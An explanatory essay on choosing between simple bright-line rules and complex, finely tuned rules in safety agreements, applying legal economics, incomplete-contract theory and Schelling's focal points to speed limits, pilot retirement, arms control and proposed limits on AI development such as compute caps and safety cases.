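# Simple bright-line rules versus optimal but complex rules in safety agreements

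## What are bright-line rules, and what would an optimal rule look like?

A safety agreement is a commitment to limit a dangerous activity. Two states can make one with each other, as in an arms-control treaty, companies in one industry can make one among themselves, or a single company can make one to the public. A bright-line rule is a simple limit, fixed in advance, such as a cap on the number of missiles or a ban on airline pilots over sixty. Anyone can tell with little judgement whether it has been broken. Such rules are easy to check but often match the danger poorly. A rule tuned closely to the danger would do more good if everyone followed it, but most of the difficulty is in getting everyone to follow it. Legal scholars and economists worked out the basic terms of the choice between these two kinds of rule for domestic law, and the choice came up again in 2025 and 2026 in proposals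 to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

### Three ways to slow a car

Suppose a legislature wants fewer deaths on country roads. It could set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, which is a bright-line rule. It could publish a table with a limit for every combination of vehicle and conditions worth distinguishing, such as 70 for a car on a dry day, 60 for the same car in rain, and 40 for a loaded truck on ice. This is a complex rule, meaning a rule fixed in advance that draws many distinctions to fit the risk closely. Or it could require everyone to drive at a reasonable speed, and leave police and courts to decide what was reasonable in each case after the act. This kind of requirement is called a standard.

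In 1996, Montana governed daytime speed on its highways with a standard that required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", given the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road and the view ahead. That March, a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at a steady 85 in a nearly new sports car, on a dry road in daylight with hardly any traffic. According to the judgment in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*, the officer thought 85 was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's attorney general could not give a number either when pressed in court. About 190 officers each enforced the law by their own judgement. The majority struck the clause down as too vague to support a criminal charge. One dissenting judge pointed out that the wording had stood since 1955 and that other drivers had apparently understood it for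 forty-three years. Standards can work for a long time if most people stay well within what they allow.

Montana's legislators later combined numeric limits with a flexible standard. *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, in the Montana Code Annotated, sets limits of 70 mph by day and 65 mph by night on ordinary highways and 25 mph in urban districts, and allows an extra 10 mph for overtaking on a two-lane road. Drivers must still slow to a reasonable and prudent speed when conditions call for it. The numeric limits act as a backstop, which means they apply even if the flexible standard would allow a higher speed.

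### Three distinctions that people merge

The legal economist Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that a law's form and its complexity are separate choices. A law is a rule if it gets its content before people act, and a standard if it gets it afterwards. Its complexity depends on how many distinctions it draws. Either form can be simple or complex, so Kaplow objected to ranking them from crude to subtle, with the posted number at one end and the standard at the other.

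Kaplow's later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), uses water pollution as its example. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide which ones qualify. The list might have three entries or three thousand, and the court might commission expert studies or spend an afternoon on the question. The assumption that standards are subtler than rules depends on imagining a court with almost unlimited time. Tax codes are rules, and they draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked to decide a fair tax bill. The distinction between setting the law's content before people act and setting it afterward is also one of degree. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, the standard already works much like a rule, and each precedent turns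 a little more of a standard into a rule.

A third distinction is whether a law regulates its target or a proxy for it. The target here is harm to people on the road, and speed is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk of that harm. A law that addresses harm directly, for instance by making drivers pay for the injuries they cause, may be very simple. The long table of speeds is detailed but still regulates only a proxy.

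A rule based on a proxy can make two kinds of error. A speed limit of 70 is over-inclusive because it forbids some harmless acts, such as a rested driver doing 80 on an empty, dry road. It is also under-inclusive because it allows some harmful ones, such as driving at 69 in thick fog. Adding more distinctions reduces both errors but makes the rule more complex.

The optimal rule is the one that would give the best results if everyone followed it and breaches always came to light. For speeding, it would hold each driver to the speed at which going one mile per hour faster would add more expected harm than the time saved is worth. That speed would depend on the car, the weather, the driver's eyesight and how the driver slept. This definition leaves out the work of writing, learning and enforcing the rule, so the optimal rule can easily be the wrong one to adopt. That doesn't make simplicity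 good in itself, since the simplest rules, as Kaplow notes, would permit every act or set one speed limit for all roads.

### What makes a rule precise

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) applies these trade-offs to a real case, the US aviation regulator's ban on flying commercial aircraft after one's sixtieth birthday. Diver, a law professor, supposed that the regulator wanted pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of finding and training replacements. The optimal rule would retire each pilot at that point. Diver then compared three ways to write this aim as a rule: the birthday rule, a ban on any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", and tables that disqualify pilots by combinations of factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight.

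Diver judged the wordings by three qualities. Transparency means the words have a well-defined meaning that everyone in the audience shares. Accessibility means people can apply the rule to a situation without great effort. Congruence, or fit, means the rule produces the behaviour its author wanted. In principle, one could measure all three by asking a sample of people to apply the rule to hypothetical cases, then recording how often they agree with each other (transparency), how long they take (accessibility), and how often they reach the answer the author intended (fit).

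The birthday rule is perfectly transparent but fits badly, since it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The tables may fit well, but they are laborious. "Unreasonable risk" looks accessible because it is short, but applying it seriously requires much the same inquiries that the tables spell out. It also looks like a perfect fit, but in practice people will read it differently, so vague wording still leads to over- and under-inclusion, through errors made in applying the rule rather than in writing it.

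Exceptions don't solve the problem either. If the regulator lets healthy sixty-year-olds keep flying, it has to define "healthy". It can use a vague phrase, a clear but silly test of strength and running speed, or the medical tables again.

The quality to prioritise depends on the setting, and some of Diver's conditions apply directly to safety agreements. When people can easily hide a harmful act, such as overfishing or the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, the rule should be transparent and accessible. When a huge number of disputes will arise, bright lines save money. When misclassifying a case has very serious consequences, the rule-maker should accept flexible or intricate formulas. When the rule needs the consent of many parties who want different things, they will tend to settle on vague language, because it requires them to agree on less. With a treaty on a dangerous technology,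 disputes will probably be few, errors in either direction could have very serious consequences, and the negotiators will disagree. Of these conditions, only the ease of hiding a breach favours a bright line, and much of the argument for simple rules in safety agreements depends on it.

### The same forms in AI

Companies build a large AI model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence,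 that a system is safe enough for a given use.

A ceiling on training compute would resemble the posted speed limit. A list of evaluations, each with a score that the model must not exceed, resembles the table. A safety case is closer to the duty to drive reasonably, since someone has to judge whether the argument is sound, but as with a licence, this can happen before the company releases the system. Diver expected licensing standards to be less transparent than outright prohibitions, because officials must predict how something large and complicated will turn out.

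Compute is also an indirect measure of danger. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The research group Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, but capability is itself only a proxy for harm. The link between compute and capability is also weakening. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

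### What a rule costs

Kaplow's economic argument starts from the fact that rules and standards cost money at different times. A rule is expensive to write because someone must first study what it should require. A standard is cheap to write, but everyone who acts under it and every court that applies it has to work out what it requires. For example, if a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, and a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per use, then after n uses the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 10 + 4n. The totals are equal at 30 uses, and the rule is cheaper after that.

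| Uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 14 |
| 10 | 110 | 50 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 100 | 200 | 410 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 4,010 |

The break-even point is the extra cost of writing the rule divided by the saving per use. That saving includes any harm averted because people behave better under the rule. Kaplow argues that people conform more closely to rules because they can find out cheaply what the law requires. If that averts another 6 of harm per use, the saving rises from 3 to 9 and the break-even point falls to 10 uses. If instead the rule is so crude that it does 2 more harm per use than the standard would, the saving falls to 1 and the rule needs 90 uses to break even. If it does 3 more harm, there is no saving and the rule never recovers its extra cost. This added harm arises because the rule is simple, not because it is a rule, and a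 legislature can reduce it by paying for a more detailed one.

Detailed rules may also be less of a burden than they seem. Kaplow's example is a complicated scheme of permitted routes for hazardous cargo. Most drivers never carry such cargo and can ignore the scheme, while the firms that carry it every week have good reason to learn it. By the same logic, a handful of large AI companies could cope with a rulebook that would be too complicated for a million motorists. The weak point is enforcement, because if outsiders need a lot of work to tell one case from another, they have to do that work whether or not the extra detail changes anyone's behaviour.

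The calculation favors rules when the situation they cover recurs, which is awkward for AI because a catastrophe might happen once or never. In the table's first row, the standard is clearly better than the rule.

The relevant frequency is closer to the number of decisions to train or release a powerful model than to the number of disasters. Kaplow is explicit that an activity can be frequent even when it rarely reaches a court, and a rule has an effect each time someone consults it and complies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published on the website of the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. That is well above one, but it can't be meaningfully compared with the break-even of 30, which came from invented costs. Even when decisions are frequent, standards do best if cases differ so much that any particular scenario is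 rare, which may well be true of the most advanced models. Cost alone therefore doesn't settle whether bright-line rules are better for AI.

A single general rule can work better than tailored rules when regulators have to learn about an industry from the industry itself, as they often do. *General and Specific Legal Rules* (Mahoney and Sanchirico, 2004) models a regulator who believes what lobbyists say. Suppose there are 100 industries, and a unit of extra care in any one of them costs that industry 0.5 and brings a benefit of 1, spread evenly over all 100. Society gains from the care, but the industry gets back only 0.01, so it lobbies for less. If the regulator writes a separate rule for each industry, each one lobbies over its own rule, and every rule is too lax. If one rule covers all the industries, each lobbyist also has to consider the care it wants from others, and the bias disappears,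 although the common rule may fit any given industry badly. The result depends on the regulator being credulous, and a sceptical one would do better with tailored rules than the model suggests.

A related weakness of standards is that large firms can influence them. In the model in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, the regulator sets the requirement after watching what firms do, which helps it learn their real compliance costs. But a firm that is large relative to its market can choose its early actions to influence the requirement, which it could not do if the rule were fixed beforehand.

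The larger omission in Kaplow's model is cheating between rivals, which the costs of writing and using a rule don't capture. The model is about domestic law, where a court can establish what someone did and impose a penalty. Two states, or two companies racing each other, may have no such court. Each may suspect the other of a breach without being able to prove it to an outsider, and each may break the agreement for fear that the other already has.

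## Why sign a contract that is known to be imperfect?

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, promise each other to test every new model thoroughly before release, and agree that a company that fails to do so will pay the other $100 million. A then releases a model a week after finishing it, and an engineer who has moved from A to B tells B's managers that the tests were a sham. B now knows that A broke the promise, but the arbitrator has only a thick test report and two conflicting accounts. Economists would call A's breach observable, because the parties can see it, but not verifiable, because they can't prove it to an outside judge.

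The fine then gives A no reason to test, because A pays the same amount whether it tests or not. If the arbitrator fines A whenever B complains, B will complain whatever A does, since a complaint is worth $100 million. If the arbitrator ignores complaints that come without proof, A never pays.

The game theorists Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit the distinction to a 1986 article by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart on when one firm should own another. Hart later shared a Nobel prize for this line of work, which he dates to the summer of 1983 in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017). In 1988, Hart and John Moore studied a buyer and a seller who can describe the goods they may trade but can't prove to a court what those goods turn out to be worth to them. Their contract can set one price for trading and another for not trading, but neither price can depend on those values. The contract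 is incomplete, meaning it doesn't say what happens in every situation that matters. Tirole (1999) wrote in a survey of the field that almost every economist would agree that real contracts are incomplete, or at least look it.

### What it costs to spell things out

Contracts also have gaps because detail is expensive. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, work out which contract is best given the cost of describing the world and the parties' behaviour. They find two kinds of gap. A contract is rigid if its duties don't vary enough with circumstances, such as a clause that requires thirty days of testing for every model. It leaves discretion if it doesn't describe the required behaviour in enough detail, such as a clause that requires testing but doesn't specify who does it. Two parties might choose a rigid clause, such as a cap on training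 compute, even if they understood its faults, because each exception would cost more to write than it was worth.

Contracts also take work to read, and Rasmusen (2001) argues in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs* that this matters as much as the cost of writing them. Each side has to decide how closely to examine the other's proposed clauses, and may reject one that would have helped both if checking it for traps is too much work. Rivals negotiating over a dangerous technology have more reason than most parties to look for traps.

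Even a small drafting cost can be enough to make a contract coarse. *Optimally Coarse Contracts* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2023) considers actions that vary continuously, such as hours of testing. It shows that if the cost comes from the difficulty of telling neighbouring actions apart when writing the contract, the best contract specifies only a finite number of levels, however small the cost is. That number can still be large, so although the theorem explains why contracts have steps, it doesn't follow that one step is enough.

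### One hundred training runs

An imperfect contract can still be worth signing. Suppose AI companies plan 100 training runs. Ten are dangerous, each with an expected loss of 50, and the other 90 are harmless and worth 2 each. The ideal rule stops only the ten dangerous runs, which prevents an expected loss of 10 × 50 = 500. A crude cap on the size of runs stops eight of the dangerous ones, preventing an expected loss of 400, but also stops 20 harmless ones worth a total of 40. Its net benefit is 360.

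If companies always obey the cap but only sometimes obey the ideal rule, the ideal rule is better only if it stops more than 360/500, or 72%, of the dangerous runs. At 70% compliance it saves 350, and the crude cap wins. The answer moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| Case | Ideal rule's saving if everyone obeys it | Cap's saving | Compliance the ideal rule must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
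| Original example | 500 | 360 | 72% |
| Cap stops 60 harmless runs, not 20 | 500 | 280 | 56% |
| Cap stops 5 dangerous runs, not 8 | 500 | 210 | 42% |
| Each dangerous run costs 500, not 50 | 5,000 | 3,960 | 79% |

The three additional dangerous runs that the cap misses do more harm than the forty additional harmless runs it stops. As the loss from a dangerous run grows, the harmless runs hardly count, and the break-even compliance rate approaches 80%, the share of dangerous runs that the cap stops. When the danger is a catastrophe, the usual complaint that crude rules forbid too much therefore matters far less than the complaint that they miss dangerous runs.

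The example overstates the cap's benefit by assuming that nobody breaks it. If companies obeyed it 90% of the time, it would save 324, and the ideal rule would need only about 65% compliance to match it. The example also overstates the ideal rule's benefit, because inspectors will make mistakes in telling dangerous runs from harmless ones. If they wrongly stopped 15 harmless runs, the ideal rule would lose 30 and need 78% compliance to match a fully obeyed cap. It would need even higher compliance if companies cheated mostly on the most dangerous runs. The example also leaves out the costs of writing and using each rule, which Kaplow's model covers.

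The arithmetic does not rule out reaching 72%, but compliance with the ideal rule depends on whether a run is dangerous. A company may know whether its own run is dangerous, and a rival may find out, without either being able to prove it. If the parties could give an arbitrator usable evidence of what they know, much of the case for the crude cap would disappear.

### Can a cleverer contract bring out the truth?

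In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that rational parties can often write a contract that works as well as a complete one, even when nobody can describe the future in advance. The parties only need to forecast what the possible outcomes will be worth to them, and can fill in the physical details later. In the paper's simplest example, a seller and a buyer don't yet know which good the buyer will need. They agree that the seller will name a good when the time comes, and that the buyer will either accept it and pay its full value or refuse it and pay nothing. This gives the seller an incentive to name the good the buyer needs.

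For harder cases, they use a procedure in which one party makes a claim and the other can challenge it. Suppose A and B agree that a training run may go ahead only if it is worth more to A than the 7 it costs B. The run is worth 4 to A, and B knows this but can't prove it. A claims that it is worth 10. The contract lets B challenge the claim, and the procedure then goes as follows:

1. A pays B a fine of 100.
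2. B offers A a choice between doing the run, and giving it up in return for 9.
3. If A takes the 9, it has shown that the run was not worth 10, and B keeps the fine.
4. If A chooses the run, the challenge has failed, and B pays 200 to a third party.

If A had told the truth, it would choose the run, since 10 is more than 9, and B would lose 100. B therefore never challenges an honest claim. If A had lied, it would take the money and be left with 9 − 100 = −91, so A doesn't lie. The arbitrator only has to see which option A picks, not find out what the run is worth. If both sides reason this through, A tells the truth, B doesn't challenge it, and neither pays a fine.

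The procedure needn't be cumbersome in daily use either. Maskin and Tirole add an opening round in which one party proposes a single action and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. In equilibrium, the parties only propose and accept. Anyone who defends bright lines by arguing that finely tuned agreements are unworkable has to answer this result.

The conditions are demanding, however. Both parties must agree beforehand on how likely each outcome is and later learn what happened. The court must be able to check whether a proposed action is possible. The parties must also either be unable to renegotiate, or be risk-averse and face unlimited fines.

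### Tearing up the penalty clause

A contract can lose its effect if people expect it to be renegotiated. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier without the test. But if the pupils expect the teacher to cancel it, they may not study.

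The fines in the challenge procedure have the same weakness. Suppose A has lied and B has challenged. A can deliberately choose the run, which makes a valid challenge fail. B then owes 200 to a third party, and both companies would rather keep that money between them. If they cancel the clause and B pays A 100 instead, A recovers its fine and ends with the 4 that the run is worth, rather than −91. B receives the fine, pays it back and bears the run's cost of 7, just as if it had not challenged, so B has no reason to challenge and A can lie.

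Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could prevent this by registering the contract publicly and going through the procedure in front of an arbitrator. The parties could also add a clause that lets either one collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second, secret contract, which would tempt each to inform on the other.

Another of their solutions uses random fines. When a challenge fails, B pays the fine to A rather than to a third party, but a lottery sets the amount. For instance, a coin toss might decide whether A receives 1,100 from B or pays B 900. If A dislikes risk, this toss may be worth nothing to it, so A has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. B loses 100 on average and also bears risk, which deters it from challenging honest claims. With large enough lotteries, the original result holds even if the parties can renegotiate.

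Ilya Segal took the rival view, as did Hart and Moore (1999) in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*. In their models the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, they are indifferent to risk, and they could end up wanting to trade any one of a great many goods. If there are 1,000 possible goods and only one will be useful, a contract that names a particular good will almost certainly name the wrong one. The parties will then renegotiate it, and since they expect this, the contract hardly affects what they do beforehand. Segal showed that as the number of possible goods grows, the benefit of even the best contract shrinks towards zero.

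The two camps disagree mostly about assumptions. The clever contract fails when complexity is combined with renegotiation and indifference to risk. Complexity alone doesn't make it fail, and neither does renegotiation alone if the parties dislike risk and fines can be large. Tirole described the profession as divided between people who build simple models of incomplete contracts and people who worry about those models' foundations, and he sympathized with both.

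Renegotiation can also be useful. Huberman and Kahn (1988), in *Strategic renegotiation*, give an example in which two parties sign a contract they expect to replace. A more complicated contract would cost more to write and enforce, and the replacement leaves them better off. Knowing that a crude cap will need revising is not in itself a reason for negotiators to refuse to sign it.

Maskin and Tirole themselves point out a limit that may matter more for safety agreements than renegotiation does. The procedure can reveal only facts that affect what the parties want when they are asked. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widget comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red if not, where nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentions colour can tie the worker's pay exactly to effort. But if nobody foresaw the colours, later claims and challenges can't recover them, because both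 parties would make the same choices whether the widget was red or blue.

Much of the danger from an AI model may be like the colour of the widget. If the harm would fall on the public and neither company's profits depend on it, no choice that one company can offer the other will reveal how large it is. The parties would have to write the danger into the contract through something they can describe and verify in advance, so they would be relying on a proxy again. A government could join as a party on the public's behalf, but it would have to know what the companies know, which is a strong condition. The theorem covers parties who share the facts, and Maskin and Tirole only conjecture that it extends to parties who don't.

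### Guarding against options nobody has thought of

So far, A and B have at least known what the other might do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops that assumption. One party, the principal, hires another, the agent, whose actions it can't see. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects there are others, and can't guess how likely they are. It therefore judges each contract by its worst possible result. Both parties care only about how much money they get on average, and the agent's pay can never fall below zero.

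Suppose the contract gives the agent a third of whatever it produces, and the principal knows of one action that would earn the agent 400 on average. The agent may have other options, but it will choose one only if that option also earns it at least 400 on average. Since the principal always receives twice what the agent does, it will receive at least 800 on average, and it can be sure of this without knowing anything else about the agent.

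A bonus gives no such protection. Suppose the known action costs the agent nothing and yields 2,400 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the contract pays the agent 800 whenever output reaches 1,000. The agent again expects 400 and the principal 800. But suppose the agent can also take an action the principal doesn't know about, which yields exactly 1,000 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. This action earns the agent 480 on average, so it switches. Average output falls to 600, which leaves the principal with 120. Under the one-third contract, the unknown action would have earned the agent only 200, compared with 400 from the known action, so it would not have switched.

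Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one, in which pay is a fixed share of output. The principal knows only a minimum for what the agent will earn. It can infer a minimum for its own payoff only if the two payoffs move together, as they do under a linear contract.

Carroll's theorem supports a simple link between the parties' interests rather than a simple limit on a proxy, so it does not prove that bright-line rules are best when the other side may act in unforeseen ways. A cap is more like the bonus than like Carroll's contract, because its effect depends on one threshold and a company gains by finding a way to land on the right side of it. Carroll's contract also pays for output itself, which is what the principal wants and which everyone can measure. The closest equivalent in safety would be a charge in proportion to the harm done, but nobody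 can measure that harm in advance or collect the charge after a catastrophe.

The result has limits within economics too. Carroll doesn't suppose that people who write contracts literally maximise their worst case, and warns against citing the result to justify linear contracts in models where the principal knows all the agent's options. Nonlinear contracts can do better in some other settings. For example, if the agent has to search for good projects, a contract that pays it only beyond some minimum can beat a linear one. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that the principal can sometimes raise its guarantee enormously by drawing the agent's share at random, although every contract in the draw should still be linear.

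### When only the company knows what safety costs

A regulator may also not know what precautions cost, and in that case a standard can do better than any rule. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* gives an example in which banks can hold either low or high capital. With the example's figures multiplied by 100, high capital benefits society by 50 per bank. It costs some banks 10 and others 100, and changing course later costs 5. The regulator must treat all banks alike and has no idea what share of them have low costs.

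If the regulator must fix a rule now, its best choice is to require nothing, for a gain of zero, because requiring high capital would bring a benefit of 50 and cost 55 on average. Under a standard, the regulator tells the banks to take due care and waits. Banks with low costs raise their capital in anticipation, and the others don't. If more than 55% have raised it, the regulator requires it of everyone. The average gain is 7.6 per bank after subtracting the cost of changing course, and it grows with the regulator's initial uncertainty.

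A standard works here because each bank is too small to affect the outcome. A single large bank can hold low capital at first, knowing that the regulator won't force it to change course if the change would cost more than it is worth. A rule fixed in advance is better in that case, provided that the bank probably has low costs. But if changing course is only moderately expensive, a standard can beat a rule even with one large bank.

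The most advanced AI developers are few and large. A company that has already spent months and a great deal of money on a model can argue that new precautions would ruin it, which resembles the case where a rule works better. But regulators know very little about what the precautions should cost, which is a reason to wait and see. The model also assumes perfect enforcement, so it doesn't cover precautions that a company only pretends to take. The economists who developed it suggest a mixture, in which a rule first excludes the lowest level of care and a standard later chooses among the remaining levels.

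### Leaving things out on purpose

The gaps discussed so far have all been regrettable, caused by missing proof, missing foresight or expensive drafting. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that a good contract often leaves out terms that the parties could easily have written and enforced. When a court cannot verify some part of the bargain, leaving other, verifiable parts open may be best. Rasmusen explains that the omitted term serves as a threat against a partner who behaves badly in ways no court can see.

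In the example of A and B, careful testing costs A 3, and B can see whether A has done it but can't prove it. B also has security research that is worth 4 to A and costs B nothing to share. Sharing is easy to verify, so the contract could require it. But if B must share in any case, A can skimp on testing, save 3 and still receive the 4. If the contract doesn't require sharing, B can share when A tests and stop when it doesn't. Skimping then saves A 3 but loses it 4, so A tests.

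Bright lines have this drawback even when the line is in the right place. Once the parties fix a duty in advance, they can no longer withhold performance in response to a breach they can see but can't prove. The argument supports leaving only the particular favours that a party could hold back out of the agreement, which can still set a firm cap on something else. It also depends on B seeing A's conduct accurately.

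*Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Klein, 2013) describes another reason Hart later gave for deliberate gaps. Contract terms act as reference points for what each side feels entitled to, so a clause written for one situation can make a different one harder to settle, because a party that would have accepted a compromise now feels cheated by it.

Parties often combine a simple contract with informal ways of holding each other to it. According to *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, a review of the field, complex contracts suit enforcement by courts, while simple ones that leave matters for later depend on reputation, repeated dealings and a sense of reciprocity. B's threat to stop sharing its research is one such informal method. It needs no arbitrator, but if B mistakes an honest testing failure for a sham and stops sharing, A has no one to appeal to and no further reason to test.

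## How does a simple line help when no court can enforce the deal?

In the last example, B shares its research for as long as A tests its models. This agreement is self-enforcing, which means it holds because each side gains more by keeping it than by cheating. B has to see a breach but doesn't have to prove it to an outsider. But A and B must also agree on what counts as a breach, and each has to expect the other to act on that understanding. A simple line can give them that shared understanding and make B less likely to end the deal by mistake.

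### Meeting without a plan

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) studied how people coordinate when they can't talk, and tried puzzles on a few dozen acquaintances and students. In one, two people had to meet in New York on a given day without having arranged a place or an hour. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another, each person had to name heads or tails and match a partner, and 36 out of 42 said heads. Answers like these are focal points, which each person picks because they stand out and because he or she expects the other person to notice that too.

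Focal points also work when the players want different things. Schelling asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies on a map. Each commander wanted as much land as possible without a fight, and the armies would clash unless both commanders independently drew the same boundary. Twenty-eight people drew it along the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines. The river might give one army the better land, but a commander who preferred a fairer boundary had no way to tell the other where to draw it.

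Extra information can weaken a focal point. In a third puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax between them without discussing it. Most respondents split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split. The new facts might have justified a fairer division, but they didn't point to any particular one.

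The samples were small and informal, and nobody's safety depended on the answers. Schelling thought real wars gave better evidence that enemies can find limits without negotiating, and he used the puzzles mainly to work out what those limits would look like.

### Why "some gas" is harder to agree on than "no gas"

Germany and its European enemies held back from using poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have settled on a partial limit, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Schelling grants that some of these limits might have made military sense or treated the two sides more equally. But unlike "no gas", a partial limit would have required each side to guess which limit the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have ended all restraint.

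The restraint was partly explicit, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed chemical weapons in war. Schelling discusses this in a later book, *Arms and Influence*, excerpted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). The protocol gave both sides a rule they could choose to keep, but Schelling argues that the threat of retaliation in kind enforced it.

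Schelling proposed a test of the same idea for nuclear weapons. Several people separately write down a limit on their use, and win a prize if all the limits match. They may restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, who may use them, or anything else. Schelling predicted that people who wrote "none at all", ruling out any use, would find others who had written the same, and that people who wrote something subtler would find few matches, but he reported no results.

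Focal points matter even though companies and governments can talk and can write down a rule of any length. Schelling accepts that focal points have less force when people can communicate, but after the signing each party still has to decide for itself whether a rival's conduct was a breach, and whether the other parties will see it that way. The game theorist Myerson (2009) makes a similar point about political leaders in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. A constitution restrains a leader if people would generally see a violation as disqualifying. If four companies sign a safety agreement and two of them regard a rival's conduct as a technicality, the other two may not be able to punish it by themselves.

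### Eroding a limit in small steps

A vague or graduated limit lets a cheater move gradually. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 100 to B, and that A can break it in twenty steps, each a loss of 10 to B. B would rather end the deal than accept the full loss of 200. But no single step is worth ending it over, so if B judges each step separately, A can take all twenty. B could threaten to respond to the first step to prevent the rest, but the threat works only if A believes that B will act at this step and not wait for the next one. When the steps are similar, B has no particular reason to act at one rather than the next.

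Schelling described the tactic earlier, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Someone facing a threat can carry out the forbidden act in increments, so that the other side never sees the one dramatic act that would trigger its response. A line without gradations makes this harder because it leaves no small first step. An army that has agreed to use no nuclear weapons plainly crosses the line by using even one, but if the limit is ten, it is much less clear why the eleventh should trigger a response.

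*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes a possible real-world example. A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required certain radars to stand on the periphery of each country's territory, but nobody could say exactly where the periphery ended. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build a later radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

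A numerical cap doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anyone can tell whether a company has exceeded a cap of 100, but ending a valuable deal because it reached 101 may look absurd. A speed limit is also a bright line, but Chayes and Chayes note that drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour above it and that the police mostly leave them alone. Schelling's argument therefore supports a total ban more strongly than a numerical cap. A cap needs something extra, such as a round number, a precedent, or a shared understanding that the parties will act on even a small excess.

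When harm builds up through many small acts, Schelling in 1956 recommended many small punishments, which is close to the opposite of drawing one line. A recipient of foreign aid may not believe a donor's threat to cut off all aid if some of it is misused, since a complete break would hurt both. A threat to cut the aid slightly after each small misuse is more believable, and the first few cuts show that the donor means it. B could similarly withhold one piece of research for each test that A skips. This works only if B can see each offence and divide the punishment as finely as the offence.

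Lines without gradations can also fail all at once. Schelling expected the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in a limited war to disappear the first time someone used one. A halt in nuclear testing carries the same risk. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay first published in 1960, discussed the halt that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a signed agreement or inspections. It argued that a complete halt would last better than a selective one in which each side chose which sizes and altitudes of test to allow itself. The simple line left little room for gradual erosion, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from openly resuming testing in 1961.

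### A deal that either side can end

Myerson uses two games to explain why a threat to leave can sustain a deal. In the first, two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 3. If both are aggressive, each gets 2. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to be friendly.

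Now suppose the same players play a second game. Each gets 5 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, the aggressor gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does best by doing what the other does. The players can therefore agree to be friendly in both games unless someone is aggressive in the first, in which case both will be aggressive in the second. A player who cheats in the first game gains 2 there but loses 3 in the second, so cheating leaves them worse off. The threat is believable because a player who expects aggression in the second game would get 2 by being aggressive and 0 by being friendly.

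Patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain a wide range of agreements in this way, a result called the folk theorem. The theorem doesn't predict which agreement they will reach, but a focal point can help them settle on one.

Myerson's players see every move. Parties to a safety agreement often don't, so a more realistic model must allow for mistakes. Suppose two rivals each gain c, compared with having no deal, in every period in which both follow the rule. They value a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now. At the end of each period, an inspection raises a false alarm with probability f if both sides complied, and an alarm with probability d if one side cheated. Any alarm ends the deal for good.

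While both sides comply, each gets c now and has a 1 − f chance of still having the deal in the next period. If V is the value of the deal to each side, then V = c + δ(1 − f)V, which gives

V = c / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

A side that cheats once gains extra now but lowers the chance that the deal survives from 1 − f to 1 − d. The expected loss is δ(d − f)V, so the deal holds if the gain from cheating is no larger than that. False alarms shorten the life of the deal and reduce the difference between what happens to an honest party and to a cheat. If f equaled d, nobody would have a reason to comply.

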